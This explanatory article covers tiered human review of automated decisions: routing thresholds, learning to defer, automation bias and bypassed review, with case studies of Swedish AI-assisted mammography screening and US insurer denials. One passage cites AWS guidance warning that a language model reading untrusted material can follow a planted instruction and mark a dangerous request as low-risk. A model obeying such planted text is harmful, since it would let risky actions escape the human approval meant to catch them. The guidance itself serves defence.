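# Staged human review of high-stakes AI decisions: escalation tiers and whether optional steps can be bypassed

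## How a tiered review system works and where a step can be skipped

In staged human review, software decides most cases on its own and people review others in steps. Banks use it for loans, hospitals for scans, welfare offices for benefit claims, and online platforms for posts that may break their rules. Organisations do this mostly to limit costs, since a caseworker cannot read a hundred thousand files a year, but few want software to make every final decision. Some cases go to a reviewer, fewer go on to a senior reviewer, and a few come back because the person affected objects.

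Each of these stages is a *tier*, with its own powers and its own reviewer, which may be software or a person. Passing a case to a higher tier is *escalation*, and whatever activates a tier is its *trigger*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes human oversight as deliberate work that organisations often divide among several people: an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, and developers who study the system's behaviour over time. It also warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The existence of a human tier therefore matters less to an applicant than whether her case reaches it and what the person there does with it.

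### One application, four tiers

An imaginary office uses software to check housing benefit applications against income records. The software gives each application a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the applicant qualifies. It grants the benefit at 0.9 or above, refuses it at 0.1 or below, and sends anything in between to a person. Cut-offs like these are *routing thresholds*. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the same layout for automated decisions in general, with two thresholds and a band between them in which the model passes the case on.

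The applicant drives a delivery van, her income varies from month to month, and she scores 0.35. Her file goes to a first reviewer, who sees the score and a suggested refusal. The reviewer can ask for payslips, then grant or refuse the application. Granting it would be an *override*, a decision that departs from the AI output. In this office, a first reviewer isn't allowed to settle cases where the rules are unclear. There is no useful rule on tips and fuel costs, so the file moves up to a senior reviewer with the authority to interpret the rules. The senior reviewer refuses the application, the letter goes out, and the decision takes effect.

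The last tier is the *appeal*, a review that happens after the decision and only if the affected person requests it. The appeal officer can reverse the refusal, but by then the applicant's rent is overdue.

If she had scored 0.08 on the same facts, nobody would have looked at her file before the refusal. The process would have had two tiers, the software and an appeal that opened only if she asked for it.

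### What opens a tier, and who can leave it shut

Designers can use five kinds of trigger to open a review tier. A fixed rule sends every case of a given kind to review, such as every refusal to a household with children. A routing threshold sends a case to review when its score falls on the wrong side. An employee can escalate a case they think someone else should look at. The affected person can request an appeal and, in some systems, an earlier review. Random selection sends a set share of cases to a human reviewer, whatever their scores.

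Whoever writes a fixed rule controls what triggers review, and an outsider can check afterwards whether staff followed the rule. A score gives the model part of that control. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises builders of AI agents (software that takes actions, such as moving money or deleting files) to let fixed rules decide which actions need approval. A language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could follow an instruction planted in that material and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Under the guide's tiers, an agent may read data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and a payment or a deletion needs stricter approval, sometimes from several people.

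Random selection is the only trigger for review that nobody involved in a case can influence. It is also better than the other triggers at showing how often the software errs on cases that no person would otherwise open.

A trigger determines when a tier opens, but not whether its review must take place. A *mandatory step* must happen before the decision takes effect, while an *optional step* happens only if someone chooses or requests it. Some mandatory steps can be skipped through a *waiver*, a formal decision by an official with the right authority. Laws differ on which steps are mandatory, optional or waivable, and a few, such as those of Colorado and California, provide human review only on request, with exceptions.

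The labels can mislead. If a rule requires review of every case in the middle band, the office can truthfully describe the step as mandatory while 90% of applicants never come near it. Absence matters too. Suppose the reviewer is on leave and the request for approval expires after two days. AWS recommends that the system then try a secondary reviewer or a manager, or else fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. If the case goes through instead, the step was optional all along, whatever the manual calls it. (Blocking is not harmless either when the case is somebody's rent.)

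Standing permissions raise a similar difficulty, because a reviewer approves a type of action once and later actions that match it proceed without further review. AWS accepts this for routine work if the permission is narrow, revocable and auditable. A blanket permission with no limits on its content in effect waives review before anyone has seen the cases it covers. AWS advises against such permissions because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions at once.

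### The routing rule

Which cases deserve a person's time? A comparison of costs gives a rule. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of one review. For a given case x, let e_AI(x) be the probability that the software is wrong and e_H(x) the probability that the reviewer is wrong. Leaving the case with the software costs L·e_AI(x) on average. Sending it to the reviewer costs L·e_H(x) + k. Escalation pays when the first sum is larger, that is, when

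L·(e_AI(x) − e_H(x)) > k

If a wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $10, a case is worth escalating only when the reviewer's error rate is more than two percentage points below the software's. If the software errs 30% of the time on a case and the reviewer 10%, escalating it saves an expected $100 before the cost of the review. If the reviewer errs 29.5% of the time, the review saves only $2.50, which is less than it costs, however unsure the software is. A case the software is 97% likely to get right is still worth escalating if the reviewer would be right 99.5% of the time, because the review saves $12.50.

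The rule goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers who built machines to recognise patterns, such as printed characters, wanted them to be able to decline doubtful cases. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to do this, and his paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the general relation between how often such a machine errs and how often it declines. Declining is called the *reject option*. It carries a constant penalty c, and the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c sure of being right. Chow's rule is the routing rule with a reviewer who is equally reliable on every case, so that e_H never varies. Then c equals e_H + k/L, and only the software's own confidence needs to be checked.

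Real reviewers' accuracy varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues gave the name *learning to defer* to systems that account for this, and they proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human decision-maker has a constant loss. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on a rare, unpigmented form. The reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the patient does better with the unsure model.

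Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. In their basic setting, the software should hand over a case only if its own expected error is at least as high as the expert's. They also showed why it helps to train the model and the hand-over rule together. If the expert always diagnoses one of two patient groups correctly, a simple model that has to serve both groups may be good at neither, whereas one that leaves the expert's group alone can use all its limited capacity on the other. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a penalty c for consulting the second decider. They were writing about chains of AI models, but with c = k/L their formula is exactly the routing rule above.

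The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate, partly because reviewers' error rates change with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly pass as healthy) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks the expert's recent record and sends fewer cases to a person whose accuracy is slipping. It beat ordinary learning-to-defer methods, though only with simulated experts. To learn from a reviewer's decisions, the system also needs someone to check them later, and many offices lack that feedback.

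The value of L depends on whose losses are counted. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing system for content moderation and estimates the cost of a missed error from the business a company loses when customers leave. On that basis, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. This figure is sensible for a firm, but a benefits office that counted only its own losses would leave out the eviction, which falls on the applicant, and would set L far too low. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, treats the choice of such a threshold as an accountability decision and calls for a written justification. That seems right, since whoever sets the threshold decides how many people get a human reviewer.

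### Why a confidence score is a poor trigger on its own

Many systems simply escalate the cases the model is least sure about. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this works well enough if the second decider is about equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the second decider is a specialist who is good at only some cases, if the answers treated as correct are unreliable, or if the cases have changed since the model was trained.

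*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged whether a text was positive or negative about a named person or thing. The researchers applied the same second step to the least confident tenth of the model's predictions on several datasets. Results improved on most datasets and got worse on one. The selected predictions included many errors, but the second step often failed to fix them.

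Cases that never enter the review queue are a more serious problem. If the software is wrong but reports high confidence, a confidence trigger won't escalate the case, so reviewers can't catch the error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are in AI models that judge which of two answers is better. On two benchmarks, errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more accounted for 41% and 25% of all GPT-6's errors, and 53% and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A system that sent only cases below 0.9 to reviewers would miss all of these errors. The share was lower for JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, at 21% and 12%.

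Li and colleagues also found a case where confidence scores helped. JEV decided the pairs where its confidence was high, and GPT-6 decided the other 31%. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But they had tuned the confidence threshold on labelled examples beforehand, and GPT-6 is a strong model that, unlike a human reviewer, does not get tired. The confidence scores were also less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one.

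Asking a chatbot how sure it is works even worse. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on legal cases. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0%, and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 in 6.7%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers an explanation. Models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The ratings predicted whether a model would keep its answer much better than whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, a right answer was rated above a wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the calibrated probabilities that a model computes internally as it picks its words, the figure was 62% to 80%, but many commercial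 models do not reveal them.

The 2000 paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimates that contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of outcome to correct for this. The benefits office could, for example, require more certainty for a refusal than for a grant. Bachar and colleagues combine several signals and train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. They also have the moderation model output the reason it cannot decide. Posts with unclear evidence go to senior reviewers, while posts that the policy doesn't cover lead to a policy change.

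None of this catches an error that the software makes every time. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that one popular check, asking a model the same question ten times and looking for disagreement, cannot catch a model that gives the same wrong answer each time. Cases unlike anything in the training data are a related danger. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats them as a reason for a model to decline to answer, separate from ambiguity. A detector for these cases can compare each new case with the training data without using the model's confidence. For the remaining errors, an office needs fixed rules and random selection to trigger review regardless of the score.

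### When the reviewer does look

A reviewer who receives a case must still catch any error in it. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrects on seeing them. It is lowered by *automation bias*, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines roughly as the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses an older psychological definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a reviewer at the benefits office doesn't notice a missing payslip because no warning appeared. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, such as refusing the van driver because the screen suggested it, even though a payslip in the file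 proves her case.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the standard review of the research, found that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A senior reviewer who sees the same score and suggested refusal may therefore add less than their seniority would suggest.

Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that the expert decides alone after the model defers, but most offices show the reviewer the AI's output. The e_H in the routing rule should therefore be the error rate of reviewers who can see that output. Automation bias raises this rate in the cases where the AI is wrong.

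### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. An office makes 100,000 decisions a year and the software gets 4,000 of them wrong. Let r be the share of those errors that the triggers route to a reviewer, u the share of routed cases that somebody actually reviews, and c, from here on, the catch rate. Then

errors left after review = 4,000·(1 − r·u·c)

With r = 0.5, u = 1 and c = 0.6, review removes 1,200 errors and leaves 2,800. Suppose half of the remaining errors harm the applicant and the other half are benefits wrongly granted, which nobody will complain about. Of the 1,400 people harmed, 70 (5%) appeal and 56 (80% of those) win, so 2,744 wrong decisions remain at the end of the year.

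If review is optional and reviewers open only half the routed cases (u = 0.5), 3,400 errors survive review. Appeals rise slightly because more people are harmed, but they correct only 68 errors, which makes up for almost none of the skipped reviews. That leaves 3,332 errors, 588 more than when review was mandatory.

Because r, u and c multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the share of errors caught. Even reviewers with a catch rate of 1 would leave 2,000 errors if half the errors never reached them. An office that reviews every routed case with a catch rate of 0.3 leaves 3,400 errors, the same number as an office that reviews half of them with a catch rate of 0.6. However, the first office would report reviewing 100% of routed cases and the second only 50%.

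The formula overstates the benefit of review because it ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Suppose the office routes 10,000 cases to find those 2,000 errors. If reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the 8,000 correct decisions, they add 400 errors, and the net reduction in errors drops from 1,200 to 800. The error rate on the routed cases then falls from 20% before review to 12% after it. Under the routing rule, review is worthwhile only if reviewing a case costs less than 8% of what an error costs.

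Reviewing ten thousand cases at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time employee for a year. If the office has budgeted for only half of that, managers have to reduce the review or delay it. They can tighten the routing threshold, which lowers r. They can leave some files unopened, which lowers u, or cut the time per file to six minutes, which probably lowers c. They can also let the queue grow, which makes applicants wait longer. If a plan promises human review without stating the hours, this choice falls to whoever is under pressure at the time.

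### Five forms of bypass

A *bypass* is any way a case can end without the human review the design provides for, whether or not anyone permitted skipping it. Bypasses differ in who skips the review and what a later inspector would find.

| Form of bypass | Who skips the step | What the file shows | What falls in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score never triggers | Whoever set the routing threshold | An ordinary automated decision | r |
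| The operator declines to escalate | An employee | Nothing, unless the office logs such choices | u |
| An official waives the step | The official | A waiver, if the rules demand a written one | u |
| The person never appeals | The applicant, perhaps unaware of the right | A closed case | Share who appeal |
| The review is nominal | The reviewer, or the manager who set the pace | A completed review | c |

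A waiver is the most visible of these, since a named person made a formal decision and can answer for it. A score that never triggers is harder to notice because no one made a choice about that case. Random selection can uncover such cases. In the example, the 90,000 cases that set off no trigger contain 2,000 errors, about 2.2%. A random check of 1,000 of these cases would find about 22 errors if the checkers missed nothing, and about 13 at a catch rate of 0.6. Without such a check, the office cannot tell whether r is 0.5 or 0.1.

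When someone doesn't challenge a refusal, it is just as hard to tell why, because the record looks the same whether they accepted a correct decision or gave up on the forms.

*Nominal review*, which takes place on paper but does not examine the case, is the form of review that an organisation can most easily mistake for success. Two common causes, according to AWS, are sending every action to people until they approve by reflex and showing them the proposed action without the reasoning or data behind it. Vague job descriptions add to the problem, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature repeatedly invokes human oversight without stating which person reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. To help detect nominal review, an organisation can follow AWS's advice to log who reviewed a case, when the request arrived and when the answer came. A run of 20-second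 approvals on files that need 12 minutes is strong evidence that reviewers are not examining them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because excellent software and inattentive reviewers both produce one. To tell them apart, an office can add files with known errors to the queue and count how many come back corrected.

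## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden: an AI score decides between one reader and two

Many of the cancers that radiologists miss on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) come to light within two years, which provides a check on their work that most reviewers lack. Most organised screening programmes in Europe also have two people read every image, a practice called *double reading*. When the two disagree, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes. In *single reading*, one radiologist decides alone.

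Double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or roughly one more for every 2,300 women, in a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It also doubles the reading work, nearly all of it on normal images, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could identify the images that need a second reader.

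### How an image moved through the trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden joined the trial. Software randomly assigned half to ordinary double reading without AI and half to the AI-supported process. In that process, a commercial system, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The developers had calibrated the system to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% of the women in the AI group scored 10, so the great majority had a single reader.

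The radiologist saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots and rated each from 1 to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. The software separately flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists were to *recall* the women in this group (call them back for further tests) unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

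Showing the score first risked automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence the readers. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was rare among similar images, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common.

A reader with a difficult case could refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it and decided together. The second reader of a high-risk image could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in the region, so the two readings were not independent. In the AI group, 3.8% of examinations went to a meeting, compared with 3.7% in the other group, although the team had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer many more cases out of anxiety.

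### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results for all the women. The trial's main outcome took longer because it was the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that number.

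| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
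| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported process found 29% more cancers than double reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the data do not establish that interval cancers fell. The trial was designed to show that the AI process led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the process passed, but the upper end of the interval was close to the limit of 1.20.

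Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 against 93). If the two groups started with about the same amount of disease, the other 65 cancers need explaining. Some were probably cancers that double reading would have caught a round later. Others may have been slow growths that would never have harmed the woman, and chance may account for part of the gap. The details are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. Later screening rounds would show how much of the gain was early detection.

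The trial also made two changes at once. It removed the second reader for most women and gave the remaining reader an AI score and, on riskier images, marks. The results therefore support the two changes together and are not evidence for single reading without AI.

### Why the tiers held

Every examination needed at least one human reader, whatever its AI score, and the design gave nobody a way to bypass that step. The trial team decided in advance which scores would trigger a second reading, and the hospital's image system kept separate worklists for single and double reading. A radiologist could add a step by asking for a consensus meeting. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process went to ordinary double reading, so software failures led to more human review. The 172 women who declined to take part also got double reading.

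Hernström and colleagues list the cases that departed from the assigned process: 342 software failures, 26 women in the AI group whose repeat images went through the standard process, and 30 women in the comparison group whose repeat images went through the AI.

The radiologists also used their authority to overrule the software. Despite the instruction to recall nearly everyone in the riskiest 1%, they recalled only 38.9% of them. Lång and colleagues report a similar share among the first 80,000 women. The software flagged 490 examinations, and the readers recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. Had the software recalled all 490 automatically, 301 more women would have come back for tests, on top of the 861 whom the readers recalled in the whole AI group. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the readers wrongly dismissed, so these figures don't show that the radiologists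 were always right to overrule the software.

The team could check whether the design was failing. They used biopsy results and the regional cancer registry to identify which women had cancer. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they compared the AI group's detection rate, 6.1 cancers per 1,000, with a floor of 3, below which they could have stopped the trial. Throughout the trial, they also watched for a fall in the overall recall rate, which could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

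### Letting the software clear images alone

MASAI's figures make a good case for no longer having radiologists read the low-scoring images. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers in 2,875 images with a score of 10, and 30 in 6,351 images with scores of 8 or 9. In the 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7 they found six, or one for about every 5,000 readings. At 50 images an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend 100 hours to find one cancer. Under the routing rule, those readings are justified only if missing a cancer is worse than spending that time. A programme with a long queue of women waiting for diagnosis could reasonably decide to use the hours for other work.

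The proposal to let AI clear such images with no human reader predates the trial. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated it on 2,652 examinations. Clearing every image scored 5 or lower cut the reading by 47% and missed 7% of the examinations with cancer, while clearing only scores of 1 and 2 cut it by 17% and missed 1%. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls such designs gate-keepers and reports that they cleared 20% to 70% of images. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

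OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the results of a Spanish trial that tested the design on women as they came in for screening. Between March 2022 and January 2024, a team in Córdoba led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot put 31,301 examinations through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every image without AI. In the other, the version of Transpara used in MASAI cleared examinations it scored from 1 to 7 without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman had standard double reading, so none depended on the software alone.

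The AI process cleared 19,917 images, cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without it. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%, compared with the 5% margin the team had set. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the investigators concluded a partly automated workflow is feasible.

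The whole gain in cancers found came from the 11,384 images that two radiologists still read, now with AI support, because clearing an image cannot find a cancer in it. Among the cleared images, the standard readers found 11 cancers that the AI process missed. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations (a three-dimensional form of mammography), which made up less than half of the total. Having one radiologist read the cleared images might have caught some of the 11. This would have added 19,917 readings, but total reading would still have been about a third below the standard process.

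### Objections to removing the last reader

The count of six cancers in MASAI's low-risk group is probably too low. It includes only cancers that radiologists found while knowing the software had rated the images low-risk. Any cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed would appear later as an interval cancer.

Thresholds can also need resetting when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system's results did not affect care, but the images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. MASAI had a mild version of this problem, with 7.2% of examinations receiving the top score when the developers intended about 10%. A badly placed threshold in MASAI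 could leave a woman's examination with one human reader instead of two, and if AI alone could clear examinations, it could leave hers with none.

Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. The Swedish programme recalls women who report a symptom, such as a lump, if the mammogram can't safely be called normal. Among MASAI's single-read examinations, symptoms led to 114 of 440 recalls. A programme that lets software clear images would need a person or a fixed rule to pick out these women first. Lång and colleagues also regard the radiologist's final decision as a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, under which they consider the position of AI as a sole reader uncertain.

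In Córdoba the parallel readers found the 11 missed cancers, but the design prevented the team from measuring interval cancers. A routine programme without parallel readers would learn of its misses from the cancer registry, up to two years late, and only if somebody linked the records. Random checks of cleared images help less here than in a benefits office with a 2% error rate, because at one detectable cancer per 5,000 images, a check of 1,000 would usually find none.

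British researchers have so far kept a person on every image. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which the AI could only add review. If the human readers decided against recall but the AI flagged the case, two or three senior readers looked again. In November 2026 the NHS began EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Women in its AI groups will have one reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier* reports that the AI will grade images before specialists read them in one group and afterwards in another. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* quotes its national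 cancer director, Peter Johnson, promising that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

### How far the Swedish result carries

All of MASAI's readings took place at one unit in Malmö, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards. The trial used X-ray machines from one manufacturer and one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups.

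The software has also been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). An update like that changes which women get a second reader, so a programme has to recheck its threshold each time.

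Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over the years, and a trial that enrolled participants for 20 months can't rule that out. A screening programme could at least detect any resulting decline in the radiologists' performance from the interval cancers in the cancer registry, but a benefits office has no equivalent registry.

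## Health insurance in the United States: automated denials, clinician sign-off and appeals

American health insurers learn of most wrongful denials only when a patient or doctor appeals, and few do. Medicare is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and private insurers run more than half of it through plans called Medicare Advantage. In 2024 these insurers denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, or 7.7% of all such requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won 80.7% of those appeals at least in part, according to an analysis by the health-policy group KFF that AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* summarises.

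Federal rules for these plans, and California's rules for many others, require a clinician to review any denial on medical grounds. Insurers may not waive that step. The two best-known disputes are about whether clinicians reviewed the denials or only signed them.

### From request to appeal

An insurer can review care before treatment (*prior authorisation*), during a stay in a facility, or when the bill arrives. Software usually checks the request against the insurer's coverage rules and approves it if everything matches. Otherwise a nurse screens it, and a *medical director*, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides whether to deny it. This process concentrates human review on denials, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients.

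A Medicare Advantage patient who disagrees with a denial has up to five levels of appeal.

| Level | Who reviews | What opens the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor at the plan who took no part in the denial | The patient or treating doctor asks |
| 2 | An outside organisation under contract to Medicare | The plan upholds its denial and must forward the file |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | The patient asks, if enough money is at stake |
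| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | The patient asks |
| 5 | A federal district court | The patient asks, if a larger sum is at stake |

Level 2 is the only appeal level that starts without a new request, so a single appeal can lead to two reviews, one of them independent. A patient who never files that first appeal gets neither review.

A faster process applies when a plan stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility. The patient must receive notice at least two days before coverage ends and can request an outside review until noon on the day before it ends, which may leave about a day to make the request.

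### PxDx: denials in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for certain tests and treatments that patients have already had. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis code is on a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, a medical director has to sign the denial.

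In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, described this last step from internal records and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

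Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In the routing rule's terms, the cost of a review, k, was higher than the amount at stake. Batch signing brought k close to zero, which made it worthwhile to deny claims that Cigna used to pay without review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It added the test after officials estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which would not have covered an ordinary review.

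Cigna disputes much of this. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code-matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that providers can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also says that no patient goes without care, because the treatment has already happened, and that providers in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that a medical director looks at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

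Some of this is persuasive. Software can check whether a code is on a list at least as well as a doctor can, and a provider can correct a missing code. But a doctor's signature on a denial implies that the doctor judged whether this patient needed this test, and the codes don't always show that.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and a Cigna doctor signed a refusal to pay for it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

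### What the court has decided about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors operated the system. Drozd held that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's decision just because the director "pushes the button". He also let the patients rely on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another competent health professional, to deny care as medically unnecessary, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm.

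The judge ruled on whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. As Courthouse News points out, a judge does not decide the merits at this stage, so no court has found that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Drozd agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not show that PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna doctor testified that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial, and it had sent none to these three. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received such a letter but says he learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article. Even patients who sue evidently find it hard to tell what kind of review their claims received.

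Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, but the rest of the case continues. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status by 29 October 2026. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

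### nH Predict: a forecast of days

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses nH Predict while patients are recovering in skilled nursing facilities, usually after a hospital stay. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients.

The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the company let nH Predict's predictions replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and it has objected to some of the families' requests for evidence because it says they rest on that "faulty premise".

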